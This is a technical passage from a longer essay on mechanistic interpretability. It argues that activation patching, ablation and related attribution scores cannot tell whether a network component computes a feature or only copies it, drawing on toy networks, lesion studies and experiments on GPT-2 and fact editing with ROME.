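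With two binary inputs there are sixteen pairs of donor and receiver, and Networks 1 and 2 give different results on only four of them. A researcher who tests only one pair will probably pick one on which both networks give the same result.

Patching MLP 1 for all sixteen pairs would still not show whether it computes its signal or copies it. If an earlier layer of Network 1 had already written "both inputs are 1" and MLP 1 only copied it, every patching result would be the same. The patches show what MLP 1 outputs and what MLP 2 does with it, but finding out how MLP 1 gets its signal requires looking further upstream.

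Interventions at a single site, no matter how many, don't show how the network produced the signal there. A sweep that tries every site in turn can also fail to locate a computation if it uses only one pair of prompts, as the first table shows. The same sweep can succeed with a pair that varies the other input.

Heimersheim and Nanda give a hypothetical example from language that works like Network 2. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and promotes "Prize". If the corrupted prompt changes only "Nobel", patching either the head or the neuron restores "Prize". If it changes only "Peace", patching the neuron still restores "Prize", but patching the head has no effect because its output is the same in both prompts. They recommend running both versions to find out which component depends on which word.

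For the layer-20 MLP, the other input could be what the prompt asks about the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda contrast "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" to find where a model determines which attribute to recall. One could insert the MLP's output from "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" into the Colosseum prompt that asks for the country. If the output already encodes "Paris", the answer should move towards "Paris". If it only identifies the landmark, and later components look up the attribute, the answer should move towards "France", which is wrong for both prompts.

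The other input is obvious in $a$ and $b$, but choosing it in a language model requires a hypothesis about the computation. A researcher who chooses badly will get an uninformative result, with no sign that it is uninformative.

### Two trained models

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, carried out this kind of test on small transformers that they had trained to extract digits. The prompt gives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$ (an input here, unrelated to the function $D$ above). The answer is the digit at that position when $N$ is written out in base $B$:

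$$y=\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D}\right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

For example, the answer for $N=255$, $B=16$ and $D=1$ is 15. An obvious algorithm would compute the quotient $\lfloor N/B^D\rfloor$ and then reduce it modulo $B$. Linear probes recovered that quotient at the token for $D$, with an $R^2$ of up to 0.96. The positions that produce the answer also rely on that token, since accuracy fell from 99.83% to 32.06% when Darade and Thorat blocked attention from those positions to it in every layer.

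The ablation fits two accounts equally well. In one, the model computes the quotient at the token for $D$ and sends it to the answer positions. In the other, the token sends only $D$, and the model combines it with $N$ and $B$ later. Darade and Thorat found that patching with donors that differ only in $D$ changed the answer to the donor's in 99.84% of cases. This result also fits both accounts, because a change in $D$ affects the quotient too.

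They therefore repeated the patch with donors that differed only in $N$, and then only in $B$. The model gave its original answer every time. If the answer positions had been using the quotient from this token, a new $N$ would have changed the answer whenever it changed the digit. The token for $D$ transmits $D$, and the answer positions don't use the quotient that is also present there. The probes could also recover the quotient to a considerable degree from networks with random weights, which is a good reason not to treat a successful probe as a sign of computation.

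Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, varied the other input on the receiver's side. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state is a bit that depends on the order of the moves. At the token for the current state, they edited the activations to encode the opposite bit and left the written token unchanged. They then tested whether the model would apply the next move to the edited state.

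It did so in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for edits of the same rank in unrelated directions. Because the edit could have inserted the next answer directly, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state fixed and changed the upcoming move. The model's next state usually changed to match. They also transplanted activations from a real run whose own next state conflicted with the receiver's move. Under the first set of rules, the model followed the receiver's move in 80% of cases and the transplanted continuation in 20%.

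The edited activations therefore serve as an input, as $u$ does in Network 2, and the model computes the next state downstream of them. How the state got into those activations is a separate question. In this experiment, the earlier layers could simply read the bit off the token, because the researchers had supplied the correct states as text.

### What goes past the site

Geiger and colleagues compare ablation with lesion studies in neuroscience, which have long faced a related confusion. A lesion destroys the cells in a region, but it can also cut fibres of passage, the axons that run through the region between other parts of the brain. Coyle and Schwarcz (2020), in *The Discovery and Characterization of Targeted Perikaryal-Specific Brain Lesions With Excitotoxins*, recount how Coyle's laboratory injected kainic acid into the striatum of rats and found that it killed the cell bodies there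 but spared the passing axons. The choice of method can change the conclusion. When researchers removed the orbitofrontal cortex of macaques by suction, the animals did worse at adapting to reversed rewards, at an approach task with a fake snake, and at value-based choice. Toxin lesions of similar extent impaired only value-based choice. To look for cut fibres, Eldridge, Mohanty and colleagues (2024), in *Aspiration removal of orbitofrontal cortex disrupts cholinergic fibers of passage*, removed the region by suction on one side of the brain in three macaques. They found weaker staining for fibres that carry acetylcholine in the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex on that side. They didn't test these animals' behaviour, so it is an inference that losing the fibres impairs the abilities. However, according to the review *Dopaminergic control of cognitive flexibility in humans and animals*,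 many studies of rodents and New World monkeys found that lesions which spare the fibres do impair reversal learning, at least for a time.

In a transformer, the skip connection, which carries the stream past each component, corresponds to the passing fibres. If "Paris" is in the stream from layer 10 onwards and the layer-20 MLP's output does not depend on it, then patching that output transfers nothing of "Paris" and the MLP scores zero. A high score therefore means that a component wrote something that made a difference, not just that a signal passed it.

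Ablating a component's output leaves signals that bypass the component intact, much as some toxins kill the cell bodies in a brain region but spare the fibres passing through it. But such a toxin also kills relay cells whose bodies lie in the region, and ablation likewise removes whatever a relay component has written. Ablation therefore still can't distinguish a component that computes a feature from one that copies it.

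Amplifying a signal raises the same problem. Suppose an earlier component writes $v$ along the direction that the unembedding reads, and the layer-20 MLP reads $v$ and adds $3v$ along the same direction. The logit is then $4v$, with $v=1$ in the clean run and $v=0$ in the corrupted run. Patching only the MLP's output raises the logit from 0 to 3, a recovery of 0.75, even though the MLP only amplifies an existing signal. The earlier component gets a score of 1, so the two scores add up to more than the whole effect. The next section covers that problem.

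A module can appear critical because it aggregates or amplifies signals from upstream, and Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give this in *Weight Patching* as a reason to look at parameters as well as activations. Heimersheim and Nanda point out a related ambiguity. A component A may affect the output only through B, or directly while B reads A and boosts or cancels its signal. Patching whole components doesn't distinguish these cases, but path patching does, because only the second has a direct route from A to the output. Path patching doesn't, however, show whether B computed anything new.

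### Patching the whole stream

When a patch replaces the entire residual stream at one position, the skip connection no longer gives any protection, because the patch also replaces the information it carries. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls the stream at the last token a "full bottleneck" for the computation there. Every update to a position is added to the stream, so no earlier component can send a signal around the patch there.

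Once the donor's stream at the last position holds the answer, patching it at that layer will give the donor's answer, and so, normally, will patching it at any later layer. Patching at the final layer always succeeds, because it copies the vector from which the model calculates its logits. Networks 1 and 2 show that a successful patch can reveal very little. Both inputs and both MLP outputs are at the same position, so patching the whole stream from $(1,1)$ into $(0,1)$ gives 4 before MLP 1, between the MLPs and after MLP 2. The first patch carries only the raw inputs, before the network has computed anything.

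A sweep over layers and positions helps trace where information goes. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) applied one to GPT-2 small, covering 12 layers and 15 token positions, with 30 pairs of prompts using sentences like the one about John and Mary. Information about a name started at the name's own token, and the prediction formed at the last position in late layers. But as the tutorial *Activation Patching the Residual Stream* (2025) explains, such a sweep doesn't show which MLP or head created the information.

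A plateau also doesn't show that computation has finished. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) concludes from a sweep of its base model that most of the relevant computation ends by layer 8 and that later layers merely preserve the information. A plateau after layer 8 can't support the claim about later layers. If they were still computing the answer from the stream at layer 8, they would do the same computation on the donor's stream after the patch, and the plateau would look the same.

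When studying the lookback mechanism, Prakash and colleagues could tell the pointer from the fetched word only because the donor story had different drinks. If the donor had used the receiver's drinks in the same order, patching either one would have given "beer". The sweep would have shown an unbroken plateau, with no sign of the fetch in the middle of it.

A failed patch of the whole stream is also hard to interpret. Shih and colleagues gave Qwen and Llama models prompts with worked examples of a task, such as translation from English to Spanish, and made receiver prompts by shuffling the examples' answers. Copying the last token's stream from the correct prompt at a single layer (block 7 in Qwen, block 8 in Llama) produced less than 2% of the gain that came from copying it at that layer and every later one. The last position may not yet have held what the model needed, or later heads may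 have overwritten it with material from the shuffled examples, which the patch had left in place at the other positions. In the proposition's notation, $r(x)$ still came from the receiver.

### Passing both tests

A component can be both necessary and sufficient for the answer without computing the feature. In each of the small networks, the MLP that copies passes both tests. The answer disappears without it and returns when its output is patched into the corrupted run. Both tests measure $D$, so passing both gives no more evidence about how the network produced $s$ than passing one.

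Token embeddings also pass both tests. The forum post *how to think about activation patching* notes that zero-ablating the input tokens will destroy a model's performance but probably teaches us little. Patching in all the embeddings from the donor run will restore the donor's answer perfectly. The embeddings come before the first layer, so passing both tests doesn't show that a site computed "Paris".

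Patching and ablation can give different results, but the difference doesn't necessarily show whether a component computes a feature or transmits it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) describes an idealised model in which patching any one of several components flips the decision, but ablating any one of them does not, because the remaining components contribute enough to keep the decision in place. Three heads that each copied the same word could produce this pattern, and so could three MLPs that each computed that word independently.

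## What ablation and patching scores measure

In the amplifier example, the earlier component scored 1 and the layer-20 MLP scored 0.75. Each score comes from a separate experiment that restores one component and recalculates everything after it. When one component feeds another, part of the same effect counts towards both. The two scores therefore add up to 1.75, and they can't be read as shares of the credit for "Paris".

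### Importance along a chain

In Network 1, MLP 1 computes whether both inputs are 1, and MLP 2 copies the result. Each scores 100% under both ablation and patching. Suppose we put ten more MLPs between them, each copying the previous one's output into a new direction. All twelve now score 100%, although eleven only copy. A researcher who counted every high-scoring MLP as a step of the computation would find twelve steps instead of one.

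Direct effects avoid the double counting because the logit is the sum of what each component writes to it. The unembedding in Network 1 reads only $v$, so MLP 2 has a direct effect of 4 and MLP 1 has none. These effects add up correctly, but they assign the whole effect to MLP 2, which copies the feature. In the longer chain, the MLP that computes the feature and ten of the relays would all score zero.

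Another option is the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a total among contributors by averaging what each adds over every order in which they could join. Here neither MLP contributes anything without the other, so each gets 2. The table shows the change in the logit on the input $(1,1)$. Patching uses $(0,1)$ as the corrupted input, and all other entries use zero as the replacement value.

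| | Role | Ablation | Patching | Direct effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1, MLP 1 | computes | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Network 1, MLP 2 | copies | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Network 2, MLP 1 | copies | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Network 2, MLP 2 | computes | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The direct effect identifies the MLP that computes the feature in Network 2, but only because the computation comes last in that network. The Shapley value divides the effect fairly among the components, but it is identical for both networks. More careful ways of attributing the effect don't help, because none of these scores depends on how a component produced its output.

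*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) provides some evidence of how much direct effects leave out in a trained model. Oskin trained a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 small architecture and split it into 46,080 components, each an MLP neuron or one channel of an attention head. For each prediction, he ranked the components by their direct contribution to the predicted token's logit. For the median prediction, the top 53 components made up 90% of the net contribution.

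He then kept a few components at the position making the prediction, set all the others there to zero, and recalculated the outputs of those he kept. A search found sets of components, with a median size of eight, that still produced the same token. Keeping the same number of components from the top of the direct ranking produced that token for only 7% of predictions. The search finds components in the set that have lost their input and restores whatever supplied it, so the top-ranked components probably failed because they depend on others that write little directly to the logit.

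This result is consistent with the top-ranked components either relaying what they receive or computing something new from it. The search also uses the known answer at every step and gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest set. When Oskin started it from random components, it often found a different set, and in a fifth of cases the two sets did not overlap.

A layer's effect on the output also doesn't show how the layer produces that effect. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B on ten school-level maths problems. Skipping a layer in the first half changed what later layers wrote much more than skipping one in the second half, but layers in both halves were about equally important for the output. An importance score based only on the output would therefore not distinguish early layers,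 which act largely through later ones, from late layers, which act more directly. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the late layers mostly refine the prediction for the current token. Their measurements show how much each layer's output changes, but don't establish whether the layer computed what it wrote.

### What patching adds and what ablation removes

Ablation and patching can also disagree about a single component. Khemais derives the reason in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* from a model in which several components each write a fixed direction $v_i$ with a strength $\alpha_i(x)$ that depends on the input. A linear readout then gives

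$$s(x) = s_0(x) + \sum_i \beta_i\,\alpha_i(x),$$

where $s_0$ is the baseline from everything else and $\beta_i$ is the weight that the readout gives to $v_i$. The network chooses answer A if $s$ is positive and answer B if it is negative.

Suppose we run the network on input B. Patching component $i$ from a run on input A replaces $\alpha_i(B)$ with $\alpha_i(A)$, and ablating it replaces $\alpha_i(B)$ with zero. Nothing else in the sum changes, so

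$$\Delta s_{\text{patch}} = \beta_i\big(\alpha_i(A)-\alpha_i(B)\big), \qquad \Delta s_{\text{ablate}} = -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(B).$$

Patching measures how much the component's output differs between the two inputs. Ablation measures how far its output on the receiver input is from zero, so either score can be large when the other is small.

Suppose the baseline is 0.5 and two components each have $\beta=1$, $\alpha=+1$ on input A, and $\alpha=-1$ on input B. The readout is $0.5+1+1=2.5$ on A and $0.5-1-1=-1.5$ on B.

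| Run on input B | Readout | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | −1.5 | B |
| Patch either component from A | 0.5 | A |
| Ablate either component | −0.5 | B |
| Ablate both components | 0.5 | A |

The patches suggest that either component can determine the answer, while the single ablations suggest that neither is necessary. These results are consistent because patching moves a component from −1 to +1, but ablation moves it only from −1 to 0. Ablating both components also lowers the readout on input A to 0.5, so the network can no longer distinguish the two inputs and answers A to both. Khemais calls this a conditional collapse.

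The identities also imply that patching can't detect a component whose output is the same on every input. If $\alpha_i$ is always 3, patching changes nothing, but zero ablation moves the readout by $-3\beta_i$. Such a component could be essential to the network even though its output contains no information about the input. Mean ablation replaces 3 with 3, so it leaves the readout unchanged, as patching does.

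Both formulas take $\alpha_i(x)$ as given, so the scores are the same whether the component computed it or copied it. The model also assumes that changing one component leaves the others' outputs unchanged, so it excludes chains, where one component reads another's output. In Network 1, the unembedding doesn't read MLP 1's direction, so $\beta$ for MLP 1 is zero and the first formula gives an effect of zero for patching it. But the logit rises by 4, because MLP 2 reads the patched value. In a network with chains, the formulas cover only direct effects.

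Khemais found the same kind of disagreement in a small transformer trained to look up values in a list of key-value pairs. A marker in the query showed whether the next token was the key itself or a scrambled version that the model had to unscramble. Patching the output of the first-layer MLP between the two formats gave a median recovery of 1.043 over 20 pairs and changed the answer in 85% of cases. But when Khemais removed the relevant directions from the weights there, the model still answered 57% of the receiver-format questions correctly.

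In almost all of the remaining answers, the model gave the value for the displayed token, as if that token were the unscrambled key. The ablation had thus disabled the unscrambling but left the lookup intact. This ties the MLP to the unscrambling, but the MLP could be either unscrambling the key or passing on a signal that a later component needs to unscramble it.

### Self-repair

In the example with two components, both were writing before the intervention. Backup components write more only after an ablation removes another component's signal, an effect called self-repair or the Hydra effect. Suppose a component adds 3 to the logit for "Paris", and a backup adds nothing while that component's signal is present but adds 2 when it is missing. Ablating the first component then lowers the logit by only 1, even though its direct effect is 3, because the backup offsets the other 2.

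Oskin measured how much the remaining components offset the removal of others. Direct contributions add up to the logit, so removing a group of components should lower the logit by the sum of their contributions if the other components' outputs stay the same. When Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 largest contributors at the position making the prediction, the predicted token's logit fell by 42%, 50% and 47% of the expected amount, respectively. The remaining components therefore offset about half of the direct loss or slightly more.

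Oskin attributes the shortfall to self-repair, but normalisation may explain part of it. Removing components shortens the final stream vector, so the last normalisation divides by a smaller number and scales up the remaining contributions. Oskin raises this problem and prefers to measure damage by the margin between the predicted token and its closest competitor. In this model, the raw logit and the margin disagreed about the direction of the effect in only 3% of cases at the median group size, but that doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from normalisation. The 42 to 50 percent figures use the raw logit and come from one small model.

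Self-repair, in which other components compensate for an ablated one, makes a small ablation effect weaker evidence that a component is unimportant. This applies equally to components that compute a feature and components that transmit it, since either kind can have a backup.

### The interaction term

Even without ablation to zero, a component can get very different scores depending on which run receives the patch. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, express the difference exactly. Let $Y(a)$ be the output on the clean prompt and $Y(a')$ the output on the corrupted one. Let $Y(a',M(a))$ be the output when the corrupted run receives component $M$'s clean activation, and $Y(a,M(a'))$ the output of the opposite patch. Then

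$$\underbrace{Y(a)-Y(a,M(a'))}_{\text{noising}} = \underbrace{Y(a',M(a))-Y(a')}_{\text{denoising}} + \mathrm{INT},$$

where INT, the interaction, is whatever makes the two sides equal. They call the noising score the natural indirect effect and the denoising score the pure indirect effect, though in the terms used here each is a component's total effect, measured against a different background.

The interaction is zero if the rest of the network responds to the component in the same way on both prompts. This was true of Khemais's additive model, where patching a component in either direction changes the readout by the same amount, with opposite signs. It is not true of all the small networks. The table gives the scores for MLP 1 with $(1,1)$ as the clean input and $(0,0)$ as the corrupted one.

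| | What MLP 1 does | Noising | Denoising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | computes "both are 1" | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Network 2 | copies $a$ | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Network 3 | computes "both are 1" | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The interaction is 4 in Networks 2 and 3 because MLP 2 combines MLP 1's signal with $b$, even though MLP 1 has already computed the answer in Network 3. A large interaction thus shows that the rest of the network uses the component's signal together with something else that changed, but not how the component produced that signal.

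Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that, for smooth networks,

$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_B.$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the difference in the component's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ is the difference in everything that bypasses the component at that point. $\bar H$ is the average second derivative of the model's output with respect to the stream, which measures how nonlinear the later layers are. When the prompts are similar, both differences are small, so the interaction tends to be small too.

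In GPT-2 small, noising and denoising ranked the attention heads almost identically on subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ in one word. The rank correlation was 0.996. On the task with John and Mary, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names. It fell to 0.509 when the corrupted prompt used three different names, so that no name appeared twice. The same comparison in GPT-2 medium gave 0.15.

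In the second version of this task, restoring a head and corrupting it can give very different scores. Head 9 in layer 9 is a Name Mover, which attends to a name and copies it towards the output. Restoring its clean activation in the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than for any other head. Corrupting the same head in the clean run lowered the difference by only 0.294, which ranked it twelfth. The interaction was −2.281.

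Other heads have the opposite pattern. Duplicate Token heads detect that a name has occurred before, and Previous Token heads copy information from one token to the next. Restoring either kind in the corrupted run (denoising) has almost no effect, because their signals matter only in combination with other heads that are still corrupted. Corrupting them in the clean run (noising) does have an effect. Induction heads fit the same pattern. Noising ranks all nine heads of these three types in the top 26, while denoising ranks only one of them there.

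Under the usability definition, a head that detects a repeated name would count as computing a feature, and a head that copies the previous token would count as transmitting one. Both have positive interactions and denoising scores near zero, but the Name Mover, which also copies, has a strongly negative interaction. The sign of the interaction therefore depends on how other heads use or replace a head's signal, not on whether the head computed it.

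A similar term arises when researchers patch several components together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define a cross-interaction between two components as the effect of corrupting both minus the sum of their separate effects. For the two MLPs in Network 1, this is $4-(4+4)=-4$, which cancels the double counting. In GPT-2 small, S-Inhibition heads steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name, and nine other heads supply the S-Inhibition heads with information. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative cross-interactions for all 36 pairs of one S-Inhibition head and one of these nine heads, as one would expect if the heads form a chain.

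Positive cross-interactions can reveal backups. For example, the noising score of head 2 in layer 10 rose from 0.05 to 0.31 once the Name Movers were removed. But a negative interaction for a single head is not enough to identify a backup. Earlier work had labelled four heads with negative interactions as backups that resemble Name Movers, but three of them had about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers were working.

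Interactions can even make a larger ablation do less damage. Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact but push towards the wrong name when its outputs are replaced. Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat such interactions as useful information about a mechanism, but note that fully separating them would require testing combinations of components, which is infeasible for large models. They could interpret the signs in GPT-2 only because earlier work had established what the heads do.

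### Comparing a swap with a deletion

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, turn the gap between patching and ablation into a measurement. Their method, called Interchange-Sobol after a family of statistics that attribute variance to inputs, intervenes twice on the same component at the last token of the prompt. One intervention swaps in the component's output from another prompt, and the other sets the output to zero. Let $Y$ be the logit of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. The two scores are

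$$\mathrm{ST}_{\text{swap}}=\frac{\mathbb E[(Y-Y_{\text{swap}})^2]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)},\qquad \mathrm{ST}_{\text{zero}}=\frac{\mathbb E[(Y-Y_{\text{zero}})^2]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

and the contrast is $\delta=\mathrm{ST}_{\text{swap}}-\mathrm{ST}_{\text{zero}}$. If $\delta$ is positive, the wrong content does more damage than no content, and they say that the component transports content. If it is negative, deletion does more damage, and they call the component a computational substrate. To keep the swaps realistic, they choose each donor from the ten prompts most similar to the receiver in logit margin and in how much each layer contributes to the answer.

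On factual prompts in GPT-2 small, the new method ranked the first layer's MLP first among the model's 24 attention and MLP blocks, while three standard importance measures ranked it between 9th and 13th. Its contrast was 0.103 and its swap score was 2.31 times its zero score, which implies scores of about 0.18 and 0.08. Replacing this MLP's output on the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved "Yahoo" from 1st to 95th among the predicted tokens.

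"Transport" here doesn't mean the same as "transmit". A component that computes a feature and writes it to the stream also transports content in this sense, since swapping its output would insert the wrong feature. Khemais's formulas show what the contrast measures in the simplest case. Suppose a component has readout weight $\beta$ and its strength $\alpha$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ over the prompts. With randomly chosen donors, the average squared effect of a swap is $2\beta^2\sigma^2$ and that of a deletion is $\beta^2(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$. Therefore

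$$\delta=\frac{\beta^2(\sigma^2-\mu^2)}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

The contrast $\delta$ is positive if the component's output varies a lot relative to its average. For a component that writes 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent, $\delta$ is positive if fewer than half of the prompts have the feature and negative if more than half do. The sign can therefore change with the set of prompts even if the component does the same thing. Using similar donors makes swaps less disruptive and lowers $\delta$, but $\delta$ still doesn't depend on where $\alpha$ came from.

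Guo and colleagues learned more about the content by controlling which part of the donor prompt differed. A factual prompt has a subject, such as a company, and a relation, such as who owns it. For the first layer's MLP, the swap score was 0.214 when the donor differed in both. Matching the subject lowered the score to 0.172, while matching the relation lowered it to 0.081, so the MLP's output depends mainly on the relation. For the attention block in the tenth layer, it was matching the subject that lowered the score, from 0.067 to 0.014.

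This is more informative about computing than the contrast is, because it narrows down what the component's output represents. But the first layer's MLP receives only the last token and whatever one round of attention has moved to that position. Prompts about ownership tend to end in different words from prompts about location, so the MLP may do little more than re-encode the final word.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether later layers use the signal. They repeated the swap while holding the outputs of late attention and MLP blocks at their clean values, which removed 82% of the swap's effect. Most of the effect therefore passes through late components that respond to the changed signal. This counts against the idea that the first MLP writes the answer directly, but it doesn't show which later components compute the answer.

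Guo and colleagues stress that the contrast depends on the task, the donors and the output measure. On the task with John and Mary, the same MLP has a negative contrast, and late attention blocks have the largest positive ones. Swaps can create unrealistic activations despite the matching, and the experiments cover only the last position of prompts with one-token answers. When the ablation used the mean instead of zero, the MLP's contrast was smaller but still positive, at 0.067.

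### Moving a computation to another prompt

If a component carries an instruction such as "add", copying its activation into a prompt that asks for subtraction should make the model add. Quirke (2026) tested attention heads for this in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*. The heads had already passed three other tests. Removing them damaged performance on a type of task, a linear probe could read information about the task from them, and restoring their activations in the same prompt repaired much of the damage.

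The clearest case is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answering questions about adding or subtracting clock times. Ablating five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other types of task. The most important of the five was in the first layer. Restoring its activations over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring them over the answer repaired only 6%. These results would usually be good evidence that the head helps to select the operation.

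Quirke then copied the head's activations from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the answer to the addition prompt rose by 1.209. It rose by more, 1.338, when the activations came from a control prompt that posed the same computation as the subtraction prompt in a different form, so the first increase is not good evidence that the head carries "add". The scores of unrelated answers in the same format rose too. The head seems to carry something general about the prompt that makes a range of answers more likely.

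A first-layer head reads only token embeddings, so any information it has about the operation must come from the words of the prompt. If it carried "add", it would most likely be relaying the word that asks for addition. Passing the transfer test would show only that later components use the activation as an instruction, much as MLP 2 in Network 2 takes $u$ as an input, and the addition itself would happen downstream. If a head had already computed the sum, moving its activation could also make the donor's answer more likely. Quirke therefore includes donors with the same answer but a different operation, which help distinguish an instruction from a finished result.

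None of the tested heads transferred a computation cleanly. In some cases the activation had almost no effect on the new prompt, in others it lowered the donor's answer, and in the rest the controls had a similar effect. Quirke ran the full test on about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task type, and some of these results lack confidence intervals.

The method might also miss a transferable instruction if there were one. As a check, Quirke took a direction known to represent a task and added it to prompts that left the task open, which raised the success rate from 27% to 80%. The same direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified a different task, as in the main experiment. Quirke also trained three small transformers to add and subtract. In one of them, a similar intervention overrode the instruction in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the strongest control, but the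 other two had not developed a compact signal to move. Quirke therefore doesn't claim that the language models lack a transferable instruction. It could be in MLPs, in directions of the residual stream or in groups of heads that the experiments didn't cover.

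## Factual recall: when a causal effect was read as a place of storage

In 2022, researchers used patching to look for where a language model stores its facts, changed the weights there, and found that the model then gave the new facts. In 2023, another group showed that such edits also succeed in layers where patching finds little effect. The dispute that followed shows why it matters whether a component computed a fact or transmitted it. Most of the experiments used GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are small by current standards, so they are more useful here for showing how researchers reached and questioned a conclusion than as evidence about current models.

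### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Space Needle, "is in downtown" and Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising in which the corrupted run adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings themselves. The patched run uses the same noisy embeddings but restores the clean state at one layer and one position. If $P$, $P_*$ and $P_{*,h}$ are the probabilities of the correct object $o$ in the clean, corrupted and patched runs, the two scores are

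$$\mathrm{TE}=P(o)-P_*(o),\qquad \mathrm{IE}=P_{*,h}(o)-P_*(o).$$

Meng and colleagues call these the total effect and the indirect effect. The total effect is the damage done by the noise, and the indirect effect is how much of that damage is repaired by restoring the state $h$.

Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the correct object by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the most effective single state, at the last subject token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring states at the last position in late layers also had strong effects, which is unsurprising because the prediction forms there. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

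The effect of restoring the whole state could peak in the middle layers even if those layers only assembled the name and stored no facts. The last token of "Space Needle" is only a fragment of the name, so its clean state in the first layers can't identify the landmark. Attention then gathers the rest of the name at that position, and restoring the state has more effect. In late layers the effect falls, because attention has already moved information from the noisy states to the final position.

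The MLP scores are more specific. They show that the MLPs wrote something useful. As with any intervention at one site, they don't show how the MLPs produced it.

### The test with severed MLPs

Meng and colleagues therefore added a test that prevented the MLPs at the last subject token from responding to the restored state. They recorded the output of every MLP at that token in the corrupted run, then restored a clean state there as before while holding the MLP outputs at the recorded values.

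With the MLPs frozen, states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention instead of the MLPs produced no such transition. The paper shows these results as curves and gives no numerical values for them in the main text.

This rules out the account in which the restored state reaches the answer through the skip connection and later attention alone, because freezing the MLPs would then have made no difference. The MLPs must respond to the subject and write something that later components depend on. The transition also roughly locates the layers where this happens, because states above them already contain what the MLPs added.

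But the test can't show that a given MLP looked up the fact. Suppose a lower layer writes a signal for "Seattle", and one MLP lies between that layer and the heads that carry the signal to the last position. The invented numbers below give the resulting rise in the "Seattle" logit in three cases.

| What the MLP does | Restore below, MLP active | Restore below, MLP frozen | Restore above the MLP |
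|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up "Seattle" from the landmark | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Copies "Seattle" to a direction the heads read | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Adds three times an existing "Seattle" signal | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The first two rows are identical. The third differs only in how much effect remains, and that difference would be hard to see in a curve averaged over many facts.

The copying account is less plausible for the MLPs as a group, because the prompt doesn't contain "Seattle" and some component has to supply the mapping from the landmark to the city. It remains plausible for any single MLP, since the test freezes the whole group at once. Alternatively, the MLPs might only turn the tokens of the name into a representation of "the Space Needle", from which later attention heads extract the city. Freezing the MLPs would then still remove the answer, even though they compute the landmark's identity and not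 its location.

A further difficulty is that freezing the MLPs' outputs both removes their normal contribution and adds vectors they computed from a name garbled by noise. Some of the lost effect may come from these vectors counteracting the restored state.

### From the trace to an edit

Meng and colleagues proposed from the traces that middle-layer MLPs respond to a subject by outputting its memorised properties, which attention in higher layers then copies to the last position. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any given fact. They tested the proposal by editing a single MLP with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

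ROME treats the MLP's second weight matrix $W$ as a memory that maps keys to values. (Vectors are columns from here on, so the matrix stands on the left.) The key $k_*$ is the MLP's average hidden activation at the end of the subject's name, taken over 50 random preceding texts. The value $v_*$ is an output vector that makes the model give the new object, and an optimiser finds it by trying to raise that object's probability while leaving the model's general description of the subject intact. The edit is

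$$\hat W = W+\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},$$

where $C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text and helps to limit the damage to other memories. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$.

After edits that inserted false facts, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine", GPT-2 XL gave the new object a higher probability than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was reworded. For neighbouring subjects, the true object had the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Edits generalised best at the last subject token, with a peak at layer 18. Meng and colleagues took this agreement with the traces as confirmation that these MLPs store the facts.

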